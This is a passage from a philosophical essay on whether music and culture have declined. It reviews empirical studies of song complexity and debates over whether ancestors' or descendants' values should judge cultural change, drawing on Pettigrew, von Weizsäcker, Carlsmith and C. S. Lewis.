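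In Kymlicka's example, it also matters who chose the change. The political philosopher David Miller, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that people have an interest in controlling their public culture. Quebecers mostly changed theirs themselves. But individual choices can add up to a result that nobody wanted. If every member of a village choir sometimes skips practice, the choir may close, even though each of them would have voted to keep it.

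Whether a loss is permanent depends partly on whether people can still access the past. *Care of the Dead* (Ford, Foster and Martel, 2025) describes a cellist who practises sonatas by Luigi Boccherini, who died in 1805, until she feels that she knows his hands and his sense of humour. Nobody writes such music now, but she can still learn to play it. Descendants who can do the same can still return to older works, an option Nebel would like to have with the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*.

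Coercion concerns how the change came about. The Long Now Foundation describes Mao Zedong's campaign against Tibetan Buddhism as an attack on the setting that had sustained fourteen Dalai Lamas. Pressure can also be less overt. *The Canadian School of Thought* explains that members of a minority may have to give up much of their own culture to participate fully in public life. Scheffler is surely right that some pressure of this kind is unavoidable, so the test must be whether the pressure is unjust, and people will disagree about which pressure is.

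Continuity and access concern how much survives. Whether the rest disappeared through choice or coercion is a separate question, because people may freely give up something precious, and a conqueror may force them to adopt something better.

The singing of the castrati shows how widely the answers can differ. From the sixteenth century, Italian church choirs that excluded women used men who had been castrated before their voices broke. These singers had a boy's vocal cords and a man's lungs, and the best became the great stars of eighteenth-century opera. By the 1820s, composers had almost stopped writing for them. In 1903 Pope Pius X ruled that boys should sing the high parts in church, and Alessandro Moreschi, usually described as the last castrato, died in 1922.

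Judged by continuity, the castrato tradition died. Castrati taught other singers, so some of their technique survived, but nobody can now make their sound. Women and countertenors (men who sing in a high register) have taken over the roles. We also have poor access to what was lost. The scores survive, but Palazzolo notes that notation records mainly pitch and, more roughly, rhythm, and that composers of the period often left the ornaments, at which castrati excelled, to the performer. Moreschi made a few recordings on the primitive equipment of the early 1900s. In opera, at least, the change was largely voluntary, as composers and audiences came to prefer other voices. The worst coercion was in continuing the tradition, because a boy of eight or nine could not meaningfully consent to the operation. Something valuable disappeared, but it would have been wrong to save it. Cohen's view can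 accommodate both judgements, since he could regret losing the sound without wanting anyone to produce it in that way.

Italian opera did better over the same period. Palazzolo traces operatic singing to central Italy in the seventeenth century, and UNESCO added the practice to its list of intangible heritage in 2023. She cites the musicologist Fabrizio Della Seta, who compared the history of Italian opera to layers of rock. The system for producing operas was at the bottom and changed slowly, musical and literary forms above it changed faster, and public taste changed fastest. Because the layers changed at different speeds, each generation always had something to learn from the last. Singers, composers and audiences made most of the changes themselves, and people can still stage the early works, if not quite as their first audiences heard them.

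Castrato singing was once part of opera, but it died out while opera changed and survived. Freezing opera in 1750 would have preserved castrato singing and prevented Verdi's operas. But a listener of that time who went to the opera only for the castrati would have had good reason to say that what he loved was gone, however well opera was doing without them.

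## Has music declined, and what would show it?

People who complain that music has declined are usually vaguer about what was lost than an operagoer who went only to hear the castrati would have been. They might mean that musicians make fewer great works, that the typical piece is simpler, that listeners care less, or that new music fails by older standards. Any of these could be true without the others. If composers spent a century writing only lullabies, the typical piece would become simpler, but parents might care about music more than ever.

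The four claims need different evidence. To show that great works have become rarer, someone would need to count them, using judges who don't favour the past, and compare the count with the number of people making music. Simplicity is easier to study, because a computer can measure it in songs from different decades. Evidence on whether listeners care less would include how much time, money and attention they give to music, and what they would give up to keep it. The fairest way to test whether music falls short of an older standard would be to write the standard down first, then have judges apply it without knowing when each piece was written. Most of the research so far is about simplicity.

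### Are typical songs simpler?

The best-known evidence of decline comes from Serrà, Corral and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music*. They analysed 464,411 recordings from 1955 to 2010. For each beat, they noted which of the twelve notes of the Western scale were sounding, and treated each combination as a word in a vocabulary. The vocabulary hardly changed, and when they ranked the combinations by how often musicians used them each year, the average correlation between two years' rankings was 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings.

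The moves between combinations did change. Serrà and colleagues drew a network for each period, linking two combinations whenever one followed the other. The clustering coefficient, which measures how often two combinations linked to a third are also linked to each other, fell from 0.65 to 0.45. The average shortest route between combinations grew from 2.9 steps to 3.2. They take this to mean that musicians were choosing among fewer moves, probably the most conventional ones. Common timbres (tone colours) also became more dominant from 1965 on. The median loudness of recordings rose by 9 decibels, or about eight times the power. Serrà and colleagues suggest that an old tune could pass for new if someone slightly simplified its chord progressions, changed the instruments and turned up the volume.

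Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of popular music*, found no such trend towards sameness. They studied 30-second extracts from 17,094 songs, 86 per cent of those in the US Billboard Hot 100 between 1960 and 2010. The variety of harmonies and timbres in the charts fell to a low around 1986, when drum machines and loud guitars dominated, then rose to a peak in the early 2000s as rap spread. Parmer and Ahn (2019), in *Evolution of the Informational Complexity of Contemporary Western Music*, used the same collection as Serrà and colleagues. They found that popular songs had become more alike in loudness over fifty years, but not in pitch or rhythm.

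These results are partly compatible, because musicians could use fewer moves between chords while the charts mixed more styles. The samples also differ. In a survey of the field, *On computational approaches to Pop music culture*, Flexer (2026) points out that the collection behind the 2012 study is proprietary and contains only features that software extracted from the sound, not the sound itself. Other researchers have questioned how Mauch and colleagues dated three stylistic "revolutions", but that criticism doesn't directly affect their findings about variety.

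The evidence on melody is more consistent. In *Trajectories and revolutions in popular melody based on U.S. charts*, Hamilton and Pearce (2024) transcribed 1,131 melodies by hand from 366 songs, the five biggest US hits of each year since 1950. The clearest sudden changes came around 1975 and 2000, dividing the hits into three periods.

| Period | Average step between notes | Range containing two-thirds of notes | Notes per second |
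|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1974 | 2.3 semitones | 7 semitones | 1.8 |
| 1975–1999 | 2.1 semitones | 6 semitones | 2.0 |
| 2000–2022 | 2.0 semitones | 5.5 semitones | 2.8 |

Tunes became narrower and more predictable in both pitch and rhythm, while the number of notes sung per second rose by more than half. Tempo rises and falls with fashion, but most of the melodic measures moved in one direction for seventy years. Hamilton and Pearce stress that five songs a year is a small sample, and it leaves out the thousands of songs that sold less well. But Flexer reports a study of 145,912 vocal tracks that also found sung pitch became less varied between 1955 and 2010.

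Lyrics have become more repetitive. Parada-Cabaleiro, Mayerl and colleagues (2024), in *Song lyrics have become simpler and more repetitive*, analysed 353,320 English lyrics from 1970 to 2020. The share of repeated lines rose in all five genres they studied. Their trend lines imply that it rose most in rap, by about 13 percentage points over fifty years, and least in country, by about 3.

How much lyrics have changed depends heavily on genre. Features of the lyrics accounted for 33 per cent of the variation in release year for rap and 25 per cent for R&B, but only 13 per cent for country, 8 per cent for pop and 7 per cent for rock. A typical rock lyric from 2015 could therefore easily pass for one from 1975. In May 2024, *Author Correction* (Parada-Cabaleiro, Mayerl and colleagues, 2024) fixed an error that had counted words of two syllables as difficult, when the cutoff should have been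 three. After the correction, vocabulary got poorer only in rap and R&B, but repetition still rose in every genre. *Semantic Homogenization in Italian Popular Music* (2026) reports similar trends in songs from a major Italian festival, so the change isn't confined to English.

Nobody knows why lyrics became simpler. Varnum, Krems and colleagues (2021), in *Why are song lyrics becoming simpler?*, studied 14,661 American songs from 1958 to 2016 and found that hits tended to have simpler lyrics in years when musicians released more new songs. Perhaps people faced with too many songs settle on those that are easy to take in. But the number of new songs and the simplicity of lyrics have both risen for decades, so the two trends may be unrelated, although Varnum and colleagues controlled for several other social trends.

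### Four centuries of notes

Seventy years is very short compared with the time that might separate us from distant descendants. Two studies from 2026 look back about four hundred years, and their findings suggest opposite answers.

Di Marco, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the evolution of melodic and harmonic structure of Western music*, collected about 20,000 pieces as MIDI files, which list the notes of a piece without storing its sound. They turned each piece into a network of notes, with links weighted by how often the piece moves from one note to another. Their main measure is high when a piece ranges widely among its notes without repeating the same moves. Classical music has declined on this measure. Jazz rose at first, then fell and levelled off. Pop, rock, electronic music and hip hop stayed roughly flat, and classical and jazz have now fallen to similar levels.

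Under this measure, playing a piece twice through would double almost every weight and halve the score, though no listener would find the piece half as complex. Di Marco and colleagues got similar results with two other measures, so this weakness probably doesn't explain the whole trend. The dates are another weakness, because they could date only about 72 per cent of the pieces and relied on a language model's estimate for anything older than 1980.

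González-Espinoza and Plotkin (2026), in *Quantifying the evolution of harmony and novelty in western classical music*, worked out the most likely key of each bar in 4,638 classical scores. To measure how widely a piece ranges among keys, they used entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread:

key diversity = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of bars in a given key, and the sum runs over all the keys in the piece. With logarithms to base 2, a piece that stays in its home key scores 0, and one that divides its bars equally among four keys scores 2. Scores rose unevenly over four centuries and were highest in the modern period. It also became harder to tell which key a bar was in.

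So classical music has become simpler in its moves from note to note and more complex in its use of keys. Both can be true because a composer can repeat a short figure while shifting it through a dozen keys. But someone who cites only one of the two studies could make four centuries of music look like a decline or an improvement.

### Why simpler music need not be worse

A string of random notes would score high on many measures of complexity, but almost nobody would want to hear it. Hamilton and Pearce warn against using their results to call recent music bad. They mention psychologist Daniel Berlyne's theory that people prefer moderate complexity. If listeners most enjoy a complexity of 5, a fall from 8 to 6 improves music for them, while a fall from 5 to 3 makes it worse. Parmer and Ahn found some support for the theory in the charts, where hits cluster more closely around average complexity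 than other songs do. The best level probably also varies between people. On Stigler and Becker's account, listeners build skill with practice, so a song that a beginner finds just right may bore an experienced listener.

Complexity can also move from one part of the music to another. The music theorist David Temperley thinks that when one element becomes harder to follow, others have to become steadier so that listeners can keep up. Rock, for example, can place its accents off the beat because it keeps strict time. Hamilton and Pearce speculate that fast streams of notes may now need simple tunes, or that musicians who can make any sound on a laptop put their ingenuity into timbre. The second idea fits the recovery in variety that Mauch and colleagues found after 1986, but not the narrowing of timbre in the 2012 study.

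A single measure can be a very poor guide to musical quality. González-Espinoza and Plotkin also scored pieces by how far their changes of key departed from those in all earlier works. Mozart ranked among the least innovative composers because he mostly used the stock harmonic patterns of his day. Scott Joplin, who wrote "Maple Leaf Rag", was fourth from the bottom. His harmonies were conventional and his originality lay in rhythm, which the measure leaves out. The simplest piece was a hymn, *The Great Physician Now Is Near*. Its writers wanted a congregation to be able to sing and remember it, and by that standard its simplicity is a strength.

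Evidence that typical songs are getting simpler, or even getting worse, also can't show that great ones are getting rarer. *Disc-Cover Complexity Trends in Music Illustrations from Sinatra to Swift* (2025) found that album covers became simpler on average between 2010 and 2025, but that the spread between simple and elaborate covers widened. If the same happened to the quality of songs, there could be more great ones even as the average fell. For example, suppose quality follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and a great song is one that scores at least 130. About one song in 740 is then great. If the average drops to 95 but the standard deviation rises to 15, about one in 100 is.

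### Where is today's Beethoven?

In *Where's Today's Beethoven?*, Holden Karnofsky asks why the most admired composers lived so long ago, when far more people now have the education, health and instruments to compose. He considers three explanations. There may have been a golden age whose culture was better at producing great art. Critics may have bad taste and unfairly favour the past. Or innovation may be like mining, where the first people to arrive pick up the gold near the surface and later ones have to dig.

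His data come mostly from rankings by critics and scholars, so they measure acclaim. The number of acclaimed figures in art, literature and music rose between 1400 and 1950. Relative to population, it was roughly constant, apart from a possible peak between about 1450 and 1650. A decline appears only when he divides by "effective population", his estimate of how many people had the schooling and living conditions that gave them a realistic chance of producing great work. He acknowledges that this estimate is rough. For recent music he uses a list of the top 1,000 albums, on which the number per year falls after about 1980. He doesn't believe that great albums became so rare, and suspects that the fall reflects the critics' judgments.

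Karnofsky thinks mining explains most of the pattern. In one field after another, acclaimed work surges when people first take it up, then declines relative to the number of people working in it. He has never seen a detailed defence of the golden age explanation and finds no clear account of what earlier cultures did better. Mining would also explain why science shows a similar pattern to art. On this view, a copy of Beethoven born today might write equally beautiful music but impress people far less, because part of what they admire in Beethoven is that he did it first.

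John Stuart Mill had a more drastic version of this worry in his early twenties. In his *Autobiography*, he recalls being "seriously tormented by the thought of the exhaustibility of musical combinations." He reasoned that the octave has few notes and that only a small proportion of their combinations are beautiful, so he feared that composers like Mozart and Weber had already found most of the beautiful ones. He later compared himself to the philosophers in *Gulliver's Travels* who worried that the sun would burn out.

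The arithmetic counts against Mill's worry that music would run out of new tunes. A tune of sixteen notes, each chosen from the eight notes of a major scale from one C to the next, can take 8¹⁶ forms, or about 281 trillion, without any variation in rhythm. If only one in a million is beautiful, that leaves about 281 million tunes. Many of them would sound nearly the same, though, so the number that feel new is much smaller, and nobody knows how much. Mill also couldn't have foreseen jazz, electric guitars or drum machines, which gave musicians new kinds of music to explore. Karnofsky's version is less vulnerable to these objections, because he claims only that finding something new takes more and more effort.

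### Nostalgia and survivors

Readers persuaded Karnofsky that he had given too little weight to biased taste. In *Reader reactions and update on "Where's Today's Beethoven"*, he passes on a comparison of *Rolling Stone* magazine's 2004 and 2021 lists of the 500 greatest songs. On both lists, quality seems to peak a few decades before publication and then mostly decline. The years that voters favoured moved forward by about 7 between the lists. They should have moved by 17 if voters simply loved the music of their youth and were the same ages both times, and stayed nearly the same if voters judged only quality.

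That looks like nostalgia plus something else, but it isn't a clean test because the 2021 voters could choose songs that didn't exist in 2004. This would push the favoured years forward a little even without nostalgia. By contrast, the average release date of the top ten films in the critics' polls that the magazine *Sight and Sound* runs every ten years has stayed around 1945. Either those films really are better, or each new generation of critics learns to admire films that already have a great reputation. One of Karnofsky's readers suggested that something similar happened with Beethoven. So much later music imitates him that he has become part of the standard by which people judge other music.

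Sport is a useful comparison because athletes' performances are easier to judge. Karnofsky plotted well-known rankings of the best baseball and basketball players and found that they also favour the past, although he has little doubt that players in both sports have improved. If people overrate old athletes, they may well overrate old musicians too.

Survivorship bias can produce the same illusion in someone with no nostalgia. Suppose 1,000 songs come out every year, with their quality always spread evenly from 0 to 100. Fifty years later, radio stations play only the best 20 songs from a given year, which average 99. A listener who hears those alongside a random selection of this year's songs, which average 50, will conclude that music has got much worse. Studies of the charts mostly avoid this problem, because the charts recorded what was popular at the time, including hits that have since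 been forgotten. Collections of classical scores do have this problem, because people are more likely to have transcribed an eighteenth-century symphony that orchestras still play than a dance that nobody has played since 1760.

Crowding may also hide great new work. One reader supposed that a few hundred years ago a hundred serious books appeared in a year and educated people discussed fifty of them, while today ten thousand appear and they can discuss only five hundred, so thousands of good books would be overlooked. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably a big part of the story, but argued that if the number of musicians grows a hundredfold, the very best should still be better than before. If talent follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 musicians will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average and the best of 100,000 about 4.4. Yet he doesn't see the most acclaimed recent works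 outranking the old ones. His argument is fair if critics find the best musician, but they may miss her among so many, and even if they find her, the biases that favour old works would count against hers.

The dispute spread to popular culture as a whole in 2025, when the critic Spencer Kornhaber asked in *The Atlantic* whether this was the worst era ever for American pop culture. He described a growing number of critics who think so, including the music historian Ted Gioia, but was not convinced. The growing stock of old songs could explain a common complaint, that they are crowding out new ones, even if new songs are just as good. If people chose at random from seventy equally productive years of recordings, only about one in seventy of the songs they played would come from the current year. Talent also moves between art forms. Karnofsky's counts of acclaimed films and albums fall shortly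 before those of television shows and video games rise, so someone who looked only at albums could mistake a change of medium for a decline.

In his update, Karnofsky suggests that people who could forget about reputations might find themselves "swimming in impressive art". That may be too optimistic, since he has no measure of quality apart from reputation either. But there is still no good evidence that great works are getting rarer, because critics' lists could reflect a shortage of critics' attention rather than of great music.

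### Do listeners care less?

The research on complexity doesn't show whether people care less about music, and figures on listening would be ambiguous too. Someone might have music on for eight hours a day as she works and never really listen to it, whereas her grandmother bought one record a month and knew every note. Varnum and colleagues speculate that background listening is one reason for simpler lyrics. If so, people could be hearing more music even though they care less about it.

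Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues counted how often people looked up song lyrics as well as how often they played the songs. Rock fans look up the lyrics of older songs more than those of newer ones, while country fans tend to do the reverse. The effects are weak, and they show which songs interest people, not how much music matters to them. Still, a general loss of interest in new songs should have appeared among country fans too.

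AI has greatly increased the supply of songs, but people don't yet listen to much AI-generated music. In October 2026, Wendel (2026) announced in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks were arriving at the streaming service Deezer each day. These tracks made up more than half of all uploads on peak days but drew only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and up to 85 per cent of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. The typical upload is now very different from the typical track people hear, so even if most uploads were dull, that would hardly affect what people listen to.

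The low share of streams doesn't prove that listeners reject this music, because Deezer keeps it out of its recommendations. Many people don't notice it when they do hear it. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports on a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries. Among streaming users, 74 per cent thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Deezer's own data show that 57 per cent of people do. If the two groups are alike, at least 31 per cent of users are mistaken. Yet 72 per cent want to know when a service recommends such music, so most people still at least say they care who made what they hear. None of this shows whether people care more or less about music than they did in 1960. Showing that would take decades of comparable data on attention, concert-going, singing and learning to play.

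### Older standards, and a verdict

Much new music clearly fails by some older standards. A jazz lover in 1960 might have prized the dominant seventh, a chord jazz musicians use to build tension before releasing it. Mauch and colleagues found that the use of such chords in the American charts fell by about 75 per cent over the next fifty years. From the late 1980s, more and more hits had no identifiable chords, mainly because of hip hop. Someone who thought a good song needed a wide-ranging tune and rich harmony would rate most of the current charts poorly, and measurements would support that judgment.

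The result depends on which old standard people choose. Today's repetitive choruses do rather well by the standards of the hymn writers, who wanted songs that everyone could remember. Older music can also fail by newer standards, as most hits of 1960 would if a hip hop producer judged them by their drum sounds. Raz would say that both judges were applying the standards of one kind of music to another. So the claim is true by some older standards, such as the jazz lover's, but false of older standards in general.

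The evidence supports a limited version of the claim that music has become simpler. The tunes of the biggest American hits have become simpler since 1950, and English lyrics have become more repetitive since 1970, though only slightly in rock and country. The results for harmony and timbre are mixed. Nobody has shown or ruled out that great works are rarer or that listeners care less.

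## Should the ancestors' standards decide, or the descendants'?

A jazz lover from 1960 would rate many of today's hits poorly, and many of today's listeners would rate his records just as poorly. Suppose a whole society's tastes changed like this. Here are invented ratings that people with the old tastes and people with the new tastes would give to the society's old and new music.

| | Old music | New music |
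|---|---|---|
| Old tastes | 10 | 4 |
| New tastes | 4 | 10 |

Before the change, people with the old tastes hear old music and rate it 10. Afterwards, people with the new tastes hear new music and also rate it 10, so listeners are as content as before. But people with the old tastes would rate the new music 4, and people with the new tastes would rate the old music 4, so the change is a loss of 6 by the old standard and a gain of 6 by the new one.

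Earlier listeners who wanted their music to last only if later generations still cared about it have no reason to mind if it disappears once people stop caring. The dispute is therefore about those who wanted it to last regardless.

Contentment is a third standard, by which nothing has been lost if the descendants enjoy their music as much as their ancestors enjoyed theirs. Few people would accept everything that follows from this standard. If a drug made people enjoy silence at 10, they would be just as content with no music at all. Comparing contentment also assumes that a 10 feels the same to both groups, which is hard to check. And if the music changes a generation before the tastes do, some people will spend their lives with music they rate 4, and their grandchildren's enjoyment won't compensate them for that.

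Old and new values don't always conflict in this way. *Values Form a Shifting Landscape (and why you might care)* gives the example of two meat-eaters, Leela and Morty, who would both like to become vegans. Leela would be glad of the change afterwards, but Morty would regret it. In the music example, the old values oppose the change and the new ones approve of it. The same could be true of both the abolition of slavery and brainwashing, so we can't distinguish them just by how the old and new values rate the change.

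According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), the economist John Harsanyi was the first to examine the problem in depth, in 1953, and the philosopher Jon Elster later asked whose perspective should count.

### Steps that people welcome

Economists usually judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. When preferences change, according to Carl Christian von Weizsäcker's *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), this is like measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks the rod can still be useful if we know how its length changes.

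Von Weizsäcker's main assumption is that people come to favour whatever they are used to. More exactly, if people prefer something to what they are used to, they will still prefer it after they get used to it. For example, someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. He calls such preferences adaptive.

In the music example, people prefer whichever kind of music they are used to, so they would not welcome a sudden switch. Von Weizsäcker asks whether they could move from one kind to the other in smaller steps, each of which they would prefer at the time, and whether such steps could also take them back. If the steps were possible in only one direction, he would consider the music they led to better.

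Suppose two styles lie between the old music and the new. Everyone rates the style they are used to at 10, the next one at 11 and the previous one at 8. Each generation gladly takes the next step, and nobody wants to go back. After three steps, people have reached the new music. Von Weizsäcker would count this as progress, even though the first generation would have rated the new music 4.

The method fails if welcome changes can lead in a circle. Suppose that people used to ballads prefer dance music, people used to dance music prefer hymns, and people used to hymns prefer ballads. These preferences can all be adaptive, yet three welcome changes bring people back to ballads. The changes can't all be progress, because ballads would then be better than themselves.

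Von Weizsäcker rules out circles with some further assumptions. One is that preferences don't flip suddenly when goods or tastes change slightly. Another is that people always prefer having more of every good, whatever their tastes. He then proves that adaptive preferences never lead in a circle. In an earlier paper, von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, started from the absence of circles and showed that there is then a single scale, V, for ranking everything people might have:

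V(y) > V(x) exactly when people used to x can reach y through improvements

This result is impressive because it finds a fixed scale without holding anyone's tastes fixed. But it assumes that more is always better, which is more plausible for consumer goods than for cultures. A pacifist may well not want more of every kind of song, since that would include songs that glorify war.

Extending the method to many generations raises another problem. Von Weizsäcker assumes that a person would choose a series of improvements over staying as she is, even knowing that her tastes will change along the way. That is plausible within one life, because the same person enjoys every step. Across generations, those who take the first step won't be there for the last, and they may reasonably refuse to start if they can foresee where the series leads.

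Even so, the method is good at identifying changes that were not progress. If a conqueror bans a people's songs and their grandchildren come to prefer the conqueror's, the grandchildren's approval doesn't count, because the people facing the change didn't want it. The same goes for what Elster called sour grapes, when people stop valuing something only because they can't have it, since they didn't welcome that change either.

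### Giving weight to both standards

Instead of looking for a path between the two standards, we could average them. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes this for individuals. He had spent years deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. His solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and to choose what is best by a weighted average of their values. If w is the weight on the old tastes, the formula for music is:

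value = w × rating by old tastes + (1 − w) × rating by new tastes

Suppose tastes are going to change anyway, and a city is deciding which music its conservatory should teach a century from now.

| Weight on old tastes | Old music | New music | Advantage of new music |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.5 | 8.5 | +3 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 8.5 | 5.5 | −3 |

The ratings are the same in every row, so the weights alone decide whether the change is good.

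The result is different if people's tastes follow whatever the conservatory teaches. Pettigrew's method uses the values people would have under each option. If the city keeps the old music, everyone will have the old tastes and rate it 10. If it switches, later listeners will rate the new music 10, but it rates only 4 by the old tastes. With a weight of 0.25 on the old tastes, the new music is worth 8.5 and the old music 10. Later listeners would have to rate the new music above 12 to justify the switch. So any weight on the old tastes counts against a change that merely leaves people as content as before.

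Pettigrew thinks some weights are more reasonable than others, though rationality doesn't dictate them. He would give more weight to selves that share more memories, beliefs and values with the present self. In a review of Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* in *Philosophy of Science*, Burri (2022) shows the difficulty through the example of Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. Fernando wants to sign now, but knows that when he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew's weights favour his present values, so he should sign. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will later prefer charity. By the same reasoning, she should commit to the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give her later values more weight because they are morally better.

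Burri seems right about this, but her solution can't settle a dispute about value drift. Ancestors and descendants who disagree about morality will also disagree about whose values are morally better, so each side will claim the extra weight.

Pettigrew also thinks past selves can earn some weight for their preferences by making sacrifices, and he argues for this with an example about a grandmother and her granddaughter, Roshni. The grandmother worked long hours to put Roshni's mother through school, and later set aside her painting and country walks to teach Roshni poetry, music and mathematics. After her grandmother dies, Roshni is leaning slightly against going to university, but she goes because her grandmother wanted her to. Few people would say Roshni was wrong to count her dead grandmother's wishes. Pettigrew goes further and argues that individuals or groups who justly benefit from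 certain sacrifices are obliged to give some weight to the preferences of the people who made those sacrifices.

A generation that inherits concert halls and music schools might therefore owe something to the people who built them. Against this kind of reasoning, the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that nobody may throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. Pettigrew answers that someone can have an obligation even if it would be wrong to enforce it. He also thinks the obligation is weaker when people neither sought the benefit nor could refuse it. We neither sought nor could refuse most of what we inherit from distant ancestors, so their claim on us is probably real but weak.

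The principle about sacrifices works better over many generations than weights based on connectedness, because connectedness depends on who is deciding. When new music replaces old, ancestors might put a weight of 0.9 on the old tastes and see a loss of 4.8, while distant descendants might put 0.1 on them and see a gain of 4.8. Without averaging, the loss and the gain would each be 6, so the average brings the two sides only slightly closer.

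Giving every generation equal weight would remove this bias, but the answer would then depend on how long each taste lasted. If one generation had the old tastes and 99 had the new ones, the change would be a gain of 5.88. A cruel custom could also count as a gain if it lasted long enough.

### Have the descendants learned something?

Neither method accounts for the possibility that the people with the new tastes know something that the others don't. If they do, their standard may deserve more weight. They could have learned it by working to acquire a value, a process Callard called aspiration on Minds Almost Meeting. She limited the term to things a person comes to value for their own sake. A woman who tries to enjoy exercise for her health is not aspiring in this sense, because she already values health. An aspirant suspects that something is good, can't yet say why, and tries to find out.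 A man who has always hated walking in cities at night might come home from Paris able to explain what is beautiful about it.

If the new listeners have learned to hear something, the old listeners' rating of 4 for the new music is a beginner's opinion, and the gain of 6 is more accurate. But people who learn to love one kind of music can usually still enjoy another. If the new listeners had only learned, we might expect them to rate both kinds at 10. Since they rate the old music 4, they have probably lost one ability while gaining another, though they may instead have learned that the old music was never very good. Callard thinks people can also lose a value through aspiration, but she gives only one example in her book and has doubts about it.

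Most drift between generations doesn't involve aspiration, because aspiration is something a person does. A pioneer may struggle for years to appreciate a new style, but her great-grandchildren grow up with it and never have to move to it from the old one. People's feeling that they have learned something doesn't prove much either. Callard warned that someone determined to see the value in a person or a field can try hard and fail, and converts to terrible causes have often believed that they had discovered the truth. The best judges would be people who know both the old music and the new music well, but after ten thousand years there may be no such people.

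### The Greeks and slavery

History seems to provide a simpler reason to let descendants' standards decide. The ancient Greeks would have objected to much of modern life, and we are glad they didn't set our values. By the same reasoning, our descendants will be glad if we don't set theirs.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who discusses this as one of Hanson's arguments, replies that almost anyone is glad to have the values they were made with. If we accidentally created a future full of beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad that we hadn't interfered. The new listeners in the music example would have approved of the change whatever tastes they ended up with, as long as the music matched, so their approval isn't evidence that the change was good.

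Carlsmith suggests asking instead whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they didn't make our values more like theirs. Aristotle defended slavery. On a traditional view of moral progress, he would come to agree that nobody is by nature another person's property if we explained why, so preventing later people from abolishing slavery would have been a mistake by his own standards.

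This test is better than asking the descendants because a change can fail it. It also distinguishes abolition from brainwashing. Aristotle might come to approve of a world without slaves, but he almost certainly wouldn't approve of one in which a tyrant had drugged everyone into obedience, even if they were happy.

Hanson gives reason only a modest role in how values changed, and he thinks the Greeks would be horrified by our values even after reflection. Carlsmith points out that this makes the Greeks a strange model to follow. We are glad they were relaxed about us, but if Hanson is right about them and we take the same attitude toward our own descendants, we should expect to be horrified too. Hanson would still have to explain why that is a good outcome.

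Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be on reflection. Hanson could be wrong about this and still be right about what causes values to change, because the cause of a change is separate from whether there are good arguments for it. If slavery had ended only because machines made it unprofitable, Aristotle might still have agreed that it was wrong once he heard the arguments.

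Slavery is a fairly easy case for Carlsmith's test, though. Aristotle thought some people lacked the capacity to deliberate and were better off with a master. This is partly a factual claim, and he could have learned it was false by getting to know the people he was wrong about. It is harder to predict what he would conclude about honour or the worth of manual work, where the disagreement depends less on facts.

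The ancient Greeks also had no single standard. Enslaved people in Athens were our predecessors as much as Aristotle was, and they valued freedom without needing a philosopher's argument for it, even if some of them objected only to their own enslavement. The ancestors whose views we know best are often those who had the leisure to write them down, but anyone who lets the ancestors' standards decide has to include those of enslaved people too.

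### Is it fair to shape descendants?

People might reflect carefully and still be appalled by their descendants' likely values. Carlsmith thinks that if they care about the future, they then have a reason to steer it, but he admits the idea makes him uneasy. Hanson would rather let descendants go their own way, and has compared controlling their values to brainwashing or lobotomising them.

C. S. Lewis made the classic case for this unease in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He believed that all the great traditions had recognised an objective moral law, which he called the Tao. He imagined a time when science would let a small group of "conditioners" in one generation choose the values of all later ones. What people called humanity's power over nature would then be the power of "a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions". The last generations would have the least power, however good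 their machines were.

Lewis accepted that adults have always shaped children. A Roman father who taught his son that it was noble to die for one's country, and believed it himself, was passing on a truth that bound them both. Lewis compared him to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. A father who taught this without believing it, because he found it useful for his son to believe it, was more like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about. Lewis thought the conditioners would be like the poultry-keeper, because they would no longer believe in any law above themselves.

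Carlsmith, in *On the abolition of man*, answers that this argument proves too much. If there is no objective moral law, it implies that ordinary parents are tyrants as well as conditioners. Parents can't avoid this by teaching only what a child would endorse, because a small child doesn't yet have settled values. A mother who teaches her son to share is helping to make him into someone who has commitments at all, rather than overriding a firm commitment to selfishness.

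Carlsmith also distinguishes changing a person from affecting who comes to exist. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Someone diverts it to another button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and beauty and is glad to be alive. This doesn't alter Alice's brain, because she never exists. Parfit argued that choices affecting distant generations mostly work this way, because they change who meets whom and which children are born.

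Lewis might reply that Bob is still a slave, because someone else chose what he would want. Carlsmith thinks this treats freedom as a fixed quantity, so any freedom the maker uses is taken from Bob. Suppose Bob gets a machine that can produce either joy or paperclips. His maker knows that he will choose joy, but Bob can think about it for as long as he likes, and nobody is threatening him. If you learned today that a powerful being had created you because it liked the values you would have, you would be no less free to leave your job.

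This argument is convincing about freedom, but a maker can act wrongly without making anyone unfree. Carlsmith's example is a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Nobody has brainwashed the copies and none of them would complain, yet creating them still looks like tyranny over the future.

The boulder example also covers only part of what ancestors do. Someone who founds a school with a permanent rule that every pupil must swear to a creed influences more than who will be born. For centuries, the school will put pressure on children who by then already exist, some of whom will want to refuse. Carlsmith thinks it matters whether people who already exist consent, understand what is happening, and are free not to take part. He would be happy for someone to try to change his values with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons. The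 school could meet his conditions by teaching its creed and letting pupils reject it.

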